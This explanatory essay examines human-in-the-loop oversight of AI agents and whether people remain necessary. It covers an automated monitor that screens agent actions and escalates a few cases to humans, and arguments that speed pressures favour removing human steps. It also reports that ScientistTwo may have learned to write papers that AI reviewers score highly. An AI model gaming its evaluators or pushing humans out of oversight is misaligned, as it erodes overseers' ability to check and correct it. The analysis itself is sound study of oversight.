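# Human-in-the-loop designs and whether people remain necessary as AI grows more capable

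## What a human in the loop is, and three meanings of "necessary"

A human in the loop is a person whose input or approval an automated process needs to continue past certain points. The loop is the cycle in which an automatic system takes in information, decides, acts, and takes in the effects of its action. Engineers have used the phrase since at least 1965, and it is now common in weapons policy, advice on using AI in medicine, and manuals for AI agents. An AI agent is an AI system that takes many steps towards a goal without instruction at each step, using tools such as a database or a web browser. Agents now do a good deal of work that people used to do, including in scientific research. Whether that work still needs a person depends on the person's place in the process and on what "necessary" means.

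### Where a person can stand

A biology project that the AI company Anthropic made public on September 23, 2026 illustrates most of the positions a person can hold in the loop. The company's researchers asked its model, Claude, to search public DNA databases for interesting, uncharacterised reverse transcriptases (enzymes that copy RNA into DNA). About 950 Claude agents then worked for 21 hours. *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026) reports that they examined more than 200,000 of these enzymes, narrowed some 3,500 candidate systems down to 20 and wrote a detailed report on each. One agent flagged a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats beside one of the enzymes, a pattern that resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system on which modern gene editing is based. The agent counted the repeats, measured the gaps between them and searched the scientific literature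 for earlier descriptions. Anthropic's scientists then found in their first laboratory experiments that the repeats produce a set of short RNAs, though nobody yet knows what the system does in nature.

People set the goal of this project but, by the company's account, did not approve the steps of the search. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that the agents themselves decided which leads to pursue. Other agents do stop for approval. Axios' *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* (2025) describes a 2025 demonstration in which Operator, OpenAI's agent for online errands, booked restaurants and bought tickets but handed control back to the user for passwords and payment details. A scientist could also have watched the enzyme search as it ran, with the power to halt it but without approving any steps. Human scientists did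 all of the laboratory work, including the experiments that checked the output at the end.

Somebody also has to answer for what an agent does. This person or body, on whose behalf the agent acts, is usually called the principal. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) includes the principal in its definition of an agent system, S = (M, H, E, U), where M is the model, H the software around it that supplies tools, memory and permissions, E the environment in which it acts, and U the user or institution that delegates the task and the authority to carry it out. The operator who approves steps, watches, or takes over may be someone other than U, and the people the system affects may be neither. In a hospital, for example, U could be the hospital itself, the operator a doctor on the ward, and the person affected a patient.

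When many agents work together, one of them, called an orchestrator, may also stand between the principal and the work. It divides the task among the other agents and collects their results. A mid-2026 article in R&D World describes an orchestrator in Claude Science, Anthropic's research workbench, that starts specialist agents for individual tasks. A reviewer agent then checks citations and calculations before the results go back to the user, so people are no longer the only ones who check the work. The same article quotes Anthropic's head of life sciences advising customers not to let Claude write clinical trials and deal with the US drug regulator by itself.

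A person can be held responsible for a process without controlling much of it. In August 2017 the US destroyer John S. McCain collided with an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The Navy blamed the crew and charged the captain with homicide. The US National Transportation Safety Board later found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, uses the case to illustrate what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", the tendency to blame whoever was operating the machine. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about human-in-the-loop arrangements in general. It classifies the ways they fail, finds that many of the failures are outside the human's control, and warns lawmakers against scapegoating.

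### In the loop, on the loop, in command

Three terms distinguish these positions by how much the process depends on the person. With a human in the loop, the process stops at certain points and waits for a person to act. With a human on the loop, it runs by itself while a person watches and can step in. A human in command decides whether and when to use the system at all, and can withdraw it. The European Commission's 2019 *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* name all three as ways to provide oversight.

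The vocabulary comes from several fields, which explains some of the confusion about it. In 1965 M. J. Pedelty, reviewing artificial intelligence for NASA, divided control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the vocabulary to three fields. In aviation, the human was there to prevent harm when the automation went wrong. In the debate on autonomous weapons, the human was there to authorise the use of force. In machine learning, people label data and rate outputs, and developers train the model on the results. Someone who uses an AI agent today may fill all three roles at once, watching for harm and approving actions, with the approvals becoming training data.

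The distinction between "in" and "on" the loop comes mostly from weapons policy. *Losing Humanity* (Human Rights Watch, 2012) separated robots that fire only on a human command (in the loop) from robots that select targets and fire under an operator who can override them (on the loop), and both from robots that act with no human input. It also counted a weapon as fully autonomous if the operator's supervision was too limited to make a difference. The following year, *Review of US Policy on Killer Robots* (Human Rights Watch and Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic, 2013) matched these terms to a US Defense Department directive, where the term for the on-the-loop kind is "human-supervised". Military officials later began to move people from the first position to the second. In February 2020 General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, who commanded the air defence of North America, told a Senate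 committee that the armed forces had to move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop because decisions had to be made faster.

DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, would drop the loop from military policy. One objection is that a person's position depends on how one defines the loop. A driver using adaptive cruise control, which keeps the car's distance from the one in front, is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but on the loop if the process is managing speed and distance. The enzyme project has the same ambiguity. Nobody was in the loop of the 21-hour search, but the larger process that produced a tested finding could not have continued without the scientists. This may be why Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) can credit the discovery to Claude with "only high-level direction from our scientists" and also describe the aim as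 research in which agents and humans collaborate at every step.

DiNapoli also objects that the phrase sets no minimum for what the person does. Someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on, knowing nothing else, is as much in the loop as an expert who studies each case. Both objections seem right, and both apply outside war too. The term can still be useful, but we learn little from a claim that a human is in the loop unless we also know which process is meant, where it waits for the person, and what the person can do at that point.

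### Three meanings of "necessary"

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine roles that lawmakers may have in mind when they require a human in the loop. The human may correct errors, stop the system in an emergency, give reasons for a decision, protect the dignity of the people it affects, or carry the liability. The human may also stand in for other people and their values, slow the process down, preserve a job, or connect the system to its users. A person can do well in one of these roles and be useless in another, so anyone who argues that people are necessary has to say in what sense. Three senses cover most cases.

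A person is *needed for the result* if the outcome would be worse or impossible without them, as when they correct errors. A person's role is *valued participation* if the same outcome is possible without people but taking part is worth something in itself, for example because people come to understand the matter or govern their own affairs. A person is *needed for control* if, without people, the process would stop serving human aims or nobody could correct it. The clearest example is the power to stop a system in an emergency.

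Suppose a doctor must approve an AI system's treatment plans before they take effect, but patients do just as well without this review. The doctor is then not needed for the result, but may still be needed for control. For example, the hospital may have set the system to shorten stays, while a patient would rather stay another week and go home able to walk. Someone must be able to notice this and refuse the plan. The doctor's part may also have value as participation, if the patient wants to talk the decision over with a person who understands it, or if a young doctor learns medicine by working through the plans.

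Conversely, a doctor can be needed for the result but control nothing. This happens when the doctor examines the patient by hand and enters a finding that the system has no other way to obtain, and the system then draws up the plan and starts the treatment by itself. A doctor who signs forty plans an hour without reading them is in the loop by definition, since no plan proceeds without the signature, but is hardly necessary in any of the three senses.

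In *The Boundaries of Automation*, Fourati, Schütze and colleagues (2026) ask which reasons for human participation would survive as AI improves. They draw a related three-way division, and the doctor's approval is among their examples. *Technical or complementarity* grounds apply where people supply something the AI lacks, as when an AI system proposes recipes and people taste them. Fourati and colleagues expect these grounds to fade unless some differences between people and machines stay useful. *Normative or developmental* grounds apply where people need or value taking part even though the AI is capable, and they last as long as people go on valuing it. *Emergence* grounds apply where the standard of success is not fixed beforehand and takes shape as a person responds to drafts and options, which the paper calls target emergence. According to the paper, these grounds do not depend on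 how capable the AI is.

The two divisions differ in two places. Emergence, if the argument for it succeeds, is a way of being needed for the result, because the result isn't settled until the person has responded. The larger difference is that Fourati and colleagues put both the physician who must authorise a treatment and the student who works through a proof in order to learn in the normative category, though the two are needed for different reasons. The student would still have a reason to work through the proof if an AI system never erred and served human aims perfectly, but the physician's power to refuse would lose most of its point. That power also has little point today if the physician cannot tell a good plan from a bad one. Evidence on whether overseers catch errors is therefore relevant to control but hardly to learning. Accountability doesn't fit neatly under either, since people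 may want someone to answer for a mistake that nobody could have prevented.

Evidence on whether people are needed for the result usually comes from comparing people, AI systems and the two together. *Augmentation* means that a person working with AI does better than the person alone. *Synergy* means that the pair does better than either the person or the AI alone. If a doctor alone picks the right treatment in 70 cases out of 100, the AI system alone in 90, and the doctor using the system in 85, there is augmentation without synergy, and the hospital would get better results from the system alone. In everyday use, "augmentation" has a looser meaning. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios in 2025 that use of its AI leaned towards augmentation (57 percent) over automation (43 percent), but the figures described whether people worked alongside the model or handed the task over, not whether they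 did better with it.

By late 2026, agents were doing a large share of the work without help in some places. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*, from August, describes a project in which Anthropic gave two models a long prompt, internet access and up to 12,500 hours of processor time within a 48-hour session, then left them to work. A binder is a small protein that latches on to a chosen target, as many drugs do, and designing one from scratch has historically taken engineers months per target. The models chose where on each target to bind, ran existing design software and screened the candidates, and they beat human experts on some targets. Business Today's *Claude finds novel enzyme in DNA* reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude now leads 26 percent of the company's own AI research and development work, up from under 1 percent in February, though people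 still supervise it. Zhu and Cai, reviewing the literature up to the end of August, find that the range of things agents can act on has grown more convincingly than the evidence that anyone can verify the outcome without relying on the model's own account. In the enzyme project, laboratory tests provided that verification, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has not ruled out that Claude will one day run the laboratory equipment too.

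## The case that people are needed only until AI improves

One reason to keep people in the loop is that AI systems make mistakes. A scientist checks the references in a draft because models sometimes invent them, and a programmer reads an agent's code because some of it does not work. If mistakes are the only reason, it weakens as AI becomes more reliable. Someone who accepts this argument can agree that people are needed today but expect them to become unnecessary, and later a hindrance. This transitional view concerns only whether people are needed for the result. It is the claim that any such need rests entirely on what Fourati and colleagues call technical grounds, which they expect to fade.

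As an AI system improves, human review can begin to do more harm than good, even if the reviewer gets no worse. Suppose the system gets a fraction e of its cases wrong, and a reviewer corrects a fraction c of these errors but also wrongly overrules a fraction f of the right answers. Review improves the outcome only if ec is greater than (1 − e)f, or equivalently if e is greater than f/(c + f). For a reviewer who corrects half of the errors and overrules 2 percent of the right answers, the break-even error rate is just under 4 percent. If the system makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases, this reviewer corrects 50 and spoils 18 right answers. If a better system makes only 10 errors, the same reviewer corrects 5 and spoils about 20. This calculation treats all errors as equally bad, but a hospital might accept twenty needless changes of plan to prevent one fatal dose.

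In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), Ross King, whose group built early robot scientists, argues that machines can already carry out the individual components of science and that the remaining problem is to integrate them. King also lists what people still do better, including the tacit side of experiments, moral responsibility, and telling important questions from merely tractable ones. Someone who thinks people are needed only until AI improves would treat most of this list as work still to be automated. Moral responsibility is harder to treat this way, because it does not look like a skill that a machine could acquire by becoming more accurate.

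### What a slow step costs

The other half of the case is about speed. Suppose that human steps take a share h of a project's time and that AI makes everything else s times faster. A project that used to take one unit of time now takes h for the human steps, which are as slow as before, plus (1 − h)/s for the rest. The whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / (h + (1 − h)/s).

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the same argument in 1967 about programs that can use extra processors for only part of their work.

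If human steps fill 10 days of a 100-day project (h = 0.1) and AI does the rest 100 times faster (s = 100), the other 90 days shrink to 0.9. The project then takes 10.9 days, about 9 times faster than before. Human steps now take up more than nine tenths of that time, so better AI hardly helps. Raising s to 1,000 lifts the overall gain only from 9.2 to 9.9, and no increase in s can lift it past 10. With s still at 100, cutting the human steps from ten days to five lifts the gain to almost 17. If they fill only one day (h = 0.01), the project takes 1.99 days and runs about 50 times faster.

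The faster the machines become, the more a manager gains by shortening or dropping the human steps, even if nobody doubts that those steps are useful. Mathematics already has gaps between machine and human speed. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, a model at OpenAI took about 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, and 17 more to formalise and verify the solution. OpenAI published it on September 8, 2026. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes mathematicians still trying to follow the working at the end of October.

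Anthropic relies mostly on automated systems to oversee its own agents. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checks each action before the agent carries it out. It analysed more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious cases reach a person. If people had approved each of those decisions, at five seconds apiece, the job would have occupied more than 8,000 of them full time for the month.

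The formula measures how long a step takes, which is a poor guide to its value. Choosing the question may take one afternoon of a year-long project, but a bad question makes the answer useless, however quickly AI produces it. The formula also applies only when the steps happen one after another. In practice, a person can often review one result while agents work on the next, so only the result under review has to wait.

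People are also not always the slowest part of research. In *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) expect AI to compress several stages of research but acknowledge that physical experiments may still limit the overall pace. Suppose laboratory work takes 50 of a project's 100 days, human decisions 10 and computation 40. Making the computation 100 times faster cuts the project to 60.4 days. Handing the decisions to equally fast machines saves another 9.9 days, which is useful but a much smaller speedup than the same change would bring to a project that runs entirely on computers. The pressure to remove people should therefore be greatest in fields such as mathematics and machine learning, where AI systems have also done the most with the least human help.

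### Research with little human input

The largest body of such work is the set of mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI released on October 6, 2026. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) counts 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. They came from an evaluation in which the company gave an unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, a single agent produced nearly every paper in response to a single prompt. The blogger thezvi, in *New Math from OpenAI*, reports that the prompt told the model to present a full solution even where the problem was "open". OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's top consumer service. The results include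 a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture (on how closely a computer can approximate the answers to certain hard problems) and an answer to a question about operator algebras that had been open since the 1940s.

The 372 problems are a little over 9 percent of those attempted. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that the true success rate may be higher, because OpenAI published only what it judged significant. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland wants the company to also publish the problems that the model failed to solve. How the model failed matters for the transitional view, because a model that stops when it is stuck needs much less supervision than one that produces a convincing but wrong proof.

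The human share of the work had also shrunk quickly. For an earlier set of ten results, described in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, people used the model to turn its arguments into manuscripts. In October human editing was the exception. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* mentions it for one write-up, on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which somebody had edited for readability.

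About 42 percent of the main results in the release came with computer-checkable proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). These proofs are written in Lean, a programming language in which a proof compiles only if each step follows. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and the other two relied on it. The company also revised fourteen others, repairing proofs and correcting claims, as Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports. None of the three withdrawn papers had a Lean proof. This broadly fits the transitional view, which predicts that referees won't be needed to find such errors where a machine can check the work.

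Lean leaves people one job, making sure that the theorem in the code is the theorem in the paper. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) shows how this can go wrong with a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. The code looks right, but Lean counts zero as a natural number, so setting a, b and c to zero refutes the statement. For around 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. Comparing two statements usually takes an expert far less time than refereeing a proof, but it can still be a large job. In another AI-written formalisation, of the classification of finite simple groups, the statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked the hardest of them carefully.

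In machine learning the standard of success is less exact, so the evidence depends more on who does the judging. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes The AI Scientist, a Sakana AI system that proposes ideas, runs experiments on a computer and writes the paper. With the organisers' consent, the team submitted three papers the system had written to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. The reviewers knew that some submissions came from AI but not which ones. One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, enough for acceptance, and the team then withdrew it as planned. The other two scored too low. The workshop accepted 70 percent of submissions, compared with 32 percent at the main conference, and the team judged that none of the three papers would have met the main conference's standard.

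People did not contribute to the text or the experiments, but they picked the most promising outputs at each stage. Yamada and colleagues point out that the system would have produced the same papers without this selection, along with others and at greater cost. A person or another system would then have had to find the good papers in a larger set. The team built an automated reviewer that might do this, and the scores it gives to papers rise steadily with newer underlying models. Its overall accuracy is close to that of human reviewers but, unlike them, it errs toward accepting papers. It accepted about half of the papers that the conference had rejected, while human reviewers in a comparable experiment made that mistake 17 percent of the time.

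This leniency is a reason for care with ScientistTwo, a system from researchers at Google Cloud. In *ScientistTwo*, Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2026) gave it 107 research problems taken from papers at leading AI conferences. By design, the system still relies on a person to set the problem. It then looked for weaknesses in the best human method, proposed and tested alternatives, and removed components one at a time to see which mattered. It improved on the human result for 86 of the 107 papers, by 25.2 percent on average. Its manuscripts also scored above the average accepted paper at two of the conferences, but those scores came from an AI reviewer, which was different from Sakana's and may be stricter. ScientistTwo revises each draft until a simulated reviewer approves it, so it could have become good at writing papers that AI reviewers score highly. The measured improvements are better evidence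 than the scores because they come from running the code.

Anthropic's estimate that Claude leads 26 percent of its AI research and development covers ordinary work inside a company. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents this as one of three measures that outsiders could use to follow AI development. The scale runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human in the loop. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4, which counts as leading, it completes most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Mint reports that over 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above and that none had reached AL5, where the system would also have to identify the problem by itself and deploy the solution. The rise in the share Claude leads, from under 1 percent six months earlier, is the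 best support here for the idea that people's share falls as models improve, but it does not show whether progress through the last levels will be as quick.

### Why better models might not be enough

In May 2026, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues argued in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that improvements in AI will not end the need for people in the natural sciences. They accept that AI is already a capable collaborator, and they exempt mathematics, where a proof checker can verify a result within seconds. In other fields, they argue, the obstacles come from how developers train and test AI systems, and larger models will have them too.

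One obstacle is the choice of problem. Bisht and colleagues point to the McNamara fallacy of measuring what is easy to measure and treating the rest as unimportant. Their running example is the search for a solid material to replace the liquid electrolyte in batteries. An AI system can generate candidates for whatever property a scientist specifies, but it does not work out whether the field is held back by the material's conductivity, its behaviour where it meets the electrode, or the difficulty of manufacturing it. They also cite an analysis of 41.3 million papers, in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others, while the range of topics under study shrank by 4.63 percent.

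Another obstacle is that the published literature leaves out much of what experimenters learn. Journals print few failed experiments, and much of what a good experimenter knows, such as which published recipes need an undocumented adjustment, is never written down. A model trained on the literature therefore learns mostly from successes. Bisht and colleagues add that such a model will favour the consensus of its field. They cite Dan Shechtman, who in 1982 observed a crystal pattern that the accepted theory ruled out, met years of hostility, and later won a Nobel Prize for the discovery. They suggest that a statistical model would probably have discarded the observation.

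Later training may narrow the range further, because developers adjust models towards the answers that human raters prefer, and raters tend to prefer familiar ones. Bisht and colleagues asked 12 models from four providers for new hypotheses extending about a hundred published papers. On the materials-science papers, ten hypotheses from a single model amounted to only 2.9 effectively distinct ones, and ten from different models amounted to 3.6. A laboratory that consults several AI systems may therefore get little more variety than it would from one. The experiment did not compare the models with human scientists, who might also propose similar hypotheses after reading the same paper.

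The remaining obstacle is feedback. Most tests of scientific AI reward one correct prediction, whereas an investigation takes months and changes direction as results come in. Bisht and colleagues cite a study of more than 25,000 agent runs in which agents ignored evidence in 68 percent of cases and revised a refuted belief in only 26 percent. Physical experiments make this harder because they are slow and somebody has to interpret the measurements.

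Bisht and colleagues dispute the claim that scale will close the gap, because a model cannot learn from more published successes what it would have learned from the failures. A larger model trained towards the same consensus would reach the same hypotheses more fluently. Extra software around the model does not help much either, since a critic agent can only choose among ideas the model has already produced. Bisht and colleagues still agree that people are needed only until AI improves, and they expect human involvement to recede wherever someone solves one of these problems. Their proposed solutions include public records of failed AI-generated hypotheses and training against physical simulators.

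Some of their reasons look weaker than they did in May. One was that a model trained on the consensus will rarely contradict it. Results in mathematics count against this: in October OpenAI's model disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how fast algorithms can be that researchers had long assumed to be true. The paper exempts mathematics from its argument, but the cause it suggests, training on published work, presumably applies to models that do mathematics too. How easily errors can be detected seems to matter more. ScientistTwo uses its failed attempts to revise its ideas, which weakens the complaint about feedback, at least for experiments that run on a computer. In Anthropic's enzyme search, an agent noticed an unexpected pattern in the DNA and followed it up, which Bisht and colleagues thought unlikely. But this happened once, and in thousands of other runs agents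 passed over the evidence.

The argument about choosing problems has held up better. People posed the problems or set the goal in nearly all of the work described above. The AI Scientist came closest to choosing its own problem, but it was given the workshop's theme. Some mathematicians suspect that OpenAI's model came up with a number of its questions itself, because the questions are so specific. But posing a question is easier than knowing that it matters. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty of the manuscripts in his field and told New Scientist that only seven seemed relevant to him.

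Of the reasons for keeping people involved, AI's lack of laboratory knowledge is the one that later results have weakened least. Google DeepMind's GNoME system predicted 2.2 million crystal structures, of which other researchers had independently made 736 by the time the predictions were published. But this reason depends on a shortage of data that somebody could in principle supply. Bisht and colleagues themselves cite a 2016 experiment in which a model trained on unpublished failed syntheses chose better reaction conditions than experienced chemists did. A machine can also learn from its own experiments. King describes Adam, a robot scientist from the 2000s that formed hypotheses about yeast genes, ran experiments with laboratory robotics to test them, and revised them in light of the results. Adam worked in one narrow field, with its background knowledge written out in logic, and nobody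 has yet shown that a general-purpose agent can do the same across the natural sciences.

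## The case that some goals cannot be settled without people

An AI system that never made a mistake would still have to know what its user wanted. Usually it can find this out, and better systems should be better at doing so. In July 2026, Fourati and colleagues argued that in tasks with target emergence, the standard is still forming, so there is nothing to find out yet. If they are right, the transitional view is wrong about such tasks.

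### What changes when a person sees a draft

The argument starts by separating the artifact, the execution and the target. The *artifact* is whatever the work has produced so far, such as an image, a plan or code. The *execution* is the way of producing it, including the tools and order of steps. The *target* is the standard by which the person judges the artifact. Fourati and colleagues define it as a "criterion-bearing evaluative structure" that determines, at least in part, what counts as success, relevance, improvement or failure at a given time. It can include the needs of an audience or the norms of a profession as well as the person's own taste.

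In their main example, a user asks for an image of a modern coffee shop. Asking for a brighter picture changes the artifact, and asking for several rough versions from different camera angles changes the execution. But after seeing the images, the user may realise that they would prefer a warm, quiet neighbourhood café, which changes the goal. Even excellent pictures of a modern coffee shop may then fail, because they no longer match what the user wants. A single remark can change the goal in this way, even when many rounds of retouching have not.

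In symbols, G₀ is the target at the start and Gₜ the target after t rounds. Ordinary optimisation keeps the target at G₀ and looks for better artifacts. Fourati and colleagues write instead

Gₜ₊₁ = Φ(Hₜ),

where Hₜ is the whole history of the exchange up to that round, including drafts, reactions and chance influences, and Φ is whatever process turns this history into the next target. They assume nothing further about Φ, so the equation states their claim without adding evidence for it. The claim is that in some tasks the target changes because of the exchange, and nobody could have worked out the final target from the first one alone.

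An exchange can change a target slightly or deeply. It *reveals* a target if the person already had it but couldn't put it into words, like a researcher who knows what a paper contributes but needs several drafts to say it clearly. It *refines* a target if a vague aim, such as writing a persuasive paper, gains definite criteria, such as clarity and rigour. It *constitutes* a target if the standard itself changes, as when a designer who wanted a minimalist look sees some alternatives and decides to put accessibility first.

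This is why Fourati and colleagues expect emergence to outlast complementary skills. A good enough sensor could replace the people who taste an AI system's recipes, but more capability does not help a system discover a standard that nobody has formed yet. This reasoning depends on the paper's restriction to "human-driven" targets, which rest on the person's own continuing judgement. If the result has to meet a particular person's standard, and that person has not formed it, then almost by definition the person has to do something. It is unclear how often both conditions hold.

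### A worked example

Fourati and colleagues mention a person who first treats quality and cost as equally important, then sees that the costs hardly vary and puts more weight on quality. They give no numbers, so suppose someone asks an AI system for kitchen designs and receives three. The person rates the quality of each out of 100. For cost, the cheapest design scores 100, the most expensive scores 0, and the third gets a score in between, in proportion to its price.

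| Design | Cost | Quality | Cost score | Total with equal weights | Total with 80% on quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | £20,000 | 60 | 100 | 80 (1st) | 68 (2nd) |
| B | £20,360 | 70 | 40 | 55 (2nd) | 64 (3rd) |
| C | £20,600 | 90 | 0 | 45 (3rd) | 72 (1st) |

A wins easily when the weights are equal. The person then notices that only £600 separates the cheapest kitchen from the most expensive and raises the weight on quality to 80 percent, which moves C from last place to first.

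This is weaker evidence of emergence than it looks. Under equal weights, a point of quality counts for as much as a point of cost, which is £6. Under the new weights, it counts for £24. C offers 30 more points of quality than A for an extra £600, so it beats A whenever a point is worth more than £20 to the person. The person's willingness to pay may have risen from £6 to £24, but more likely they would have paid £24 all along, and "equally important" was a poor way to express it. Decision analysts know this problem well. The UK government's guide *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024) tells analysts never to set weights by importance alone, because the weights must also reflect how much the options differ. Safety matters a great deal in a family car, but if all the cars being considered are about equally safe, it should count for little in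 the choice. An AI system could apply this rule as soon as it had the prices.

A different version of the story makes a better case. Suppose design B has a long bench under the window, which the person never asked for. They picture their children doing homework there while somebody cooks, decide they want a kitchen the family can sit in, and now choose B. No weighting of the quality and cost scores in the table puts B first, so the person must have added a criterion rather than corrected the weights.

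A sceptic can still reply that the person always wanted a sociable home and only learned from the bench how to have one. Fourati and colleagues accept this kind of reply where an exchange merely reveals a target, but think it fails where the standard changes. I think it holds in more cases than they allow.

The designer may have wanted both a minimalist look and an accessible layout in order to make a product that people enjoy using. If a higher aim like this is definite enough to settle the choice between them, a capable system could work from it directly. The argument that goals emerge along the way therefore depends on cases where the higher aim is too vague to settle the choice.

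### Do people already have the preferences?

Slovic's 1995 review *The Construction of Preference* presents much of the evidence that people often lack settled preferences. In one experiment in a Las Vegas casino, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people two bets. One gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The other gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average, and people chose them about equally often. The researchers also asked each person the lowest price they would accept for each bet. Of those who had chosen the safer bet, 87 percent put a higher price on the riskier one.

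The early explanation was that when people price a bet, they start from the amount they could win and adjust it imprecisely, but when they choose between bets, they focus more on the odds. For years, economists tried and failed to eliminate these reversals with higher stakes and tighter controls. They finally disappeared in experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Slovic concludes that people construct their preferences on the spot when decisions are complex or unfamiliar.

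The reversals support Fourati and colleagues' argument, but they do not make preferences unpredictable. Lichtenstein and Slovic predicted the reversals before they found them, and an AI system could presumably predict both a person's choice and their prices. But it could not determine which of the two answers was the person's real preference, however accurate its predictions were.

Fourati and colleagues also draw on Herbert Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), which argued that people look for an option that is good enough instead of the best one, now known as satisficing. Their standard for "good enough" rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they are not. This only partly supports the argument, because Simon's choosers behave this way for lack of knowledge and computing power. Simon's appendix shows that someone selling a house could calculate the best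 price to hold out for each day, given the probabilities of the offers, and a capable AI system could do that for them. Simon's remark that an organism "doesn't know how well it likes cheese until it has eaten cheese" is more useful, because there experience changes the standard itself.

The argument also draws on research on planning and design. In 1973 Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber described "wicked" problems, which change as people try to solve them. A city that plans a new road to relieve traffic may learn from the objections that its residents would rather have fewer cars. Later studies found that designers, too, keep revising the problem as they develop solutions. Rittel and Webber wrote about planning for whole communities, whereas Fourati and colleagues mostly model one user, though they expect the point to extend to groups. The public may need to deliberate about its priorities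 for research for a similar reason.

The most direct evidence comes from people who judge the output of AI systems. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine developers grade a language model's outputs and choose criteria for an automatic grader. The developers needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading also helped them define those criteria. Even those who graded some outputs first kept refining their criteria, and participants went back to change earlier grades. The researchers call this criteria drift. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), which presents a newer scoring tool, still treats criteria drift as how people work in practice.

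Nine developers is a small sample, and criteria can change for less interesting reasons. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), participants also adapted their criteria after they saw outputs, and the researchers ask how much of this was genuine drift and how much was a reaction to those particular outputs. Simon et al. (2008), a group led by a different Simon, found that the changes in people's preferences while making a decision had faded after a week in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. Such preferences are constructed, but they would be a poor basis for a long-term choice such as the design of a kitchen.

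Fourati and colleagues suggest a test, which they have not run. Researchers would give people with similar starting aims different but equally reasonable sequences of proposals. If the proposals only help people express preferences they already have, most should end up with similar targets. If targets instead emerge during the process, they should differ systematically with the sequence. Fourati and colleagues acknowledge that unstable preferences or ordinary changes of mind could look much the same. Asking the participants again a few weeks later would help separate a new standard from a passing reaction.

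### Could an AI predict where the person would end up?

Attempts to predict individual people have had limited success so far. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave a language model each person's answers to more than 500 questions, then put new questions to both the person and this "digital twin". Across 19 studies with 164 outcomes, the twins averaged 0.748 on a measure of closeness where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.746 for models given only 14 demographic facts about the person and 0.629 for random answers. The correlation between the twins' answers and the real ones averaged only 0.20. But models have improved since, and Peng and colleagues cite an earlier study that reported much better results with twins built from two-hour interviews. These figures are therefore a weak basis for claiming that people will always be needed.

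Fourati and colleagues agree that better prediction removes the need to ask people who have a stable preference and merely express it badly. The harder case is a system that predicts the target a person would reach after long exploration. One of their replies is that small errors accumulate. In their appendix, they imagine a target with two possible values that has a 5 percent chance of flipping at random in each round. The chance of predicting the whole path correctly over 100 rounds is at most 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 percent.

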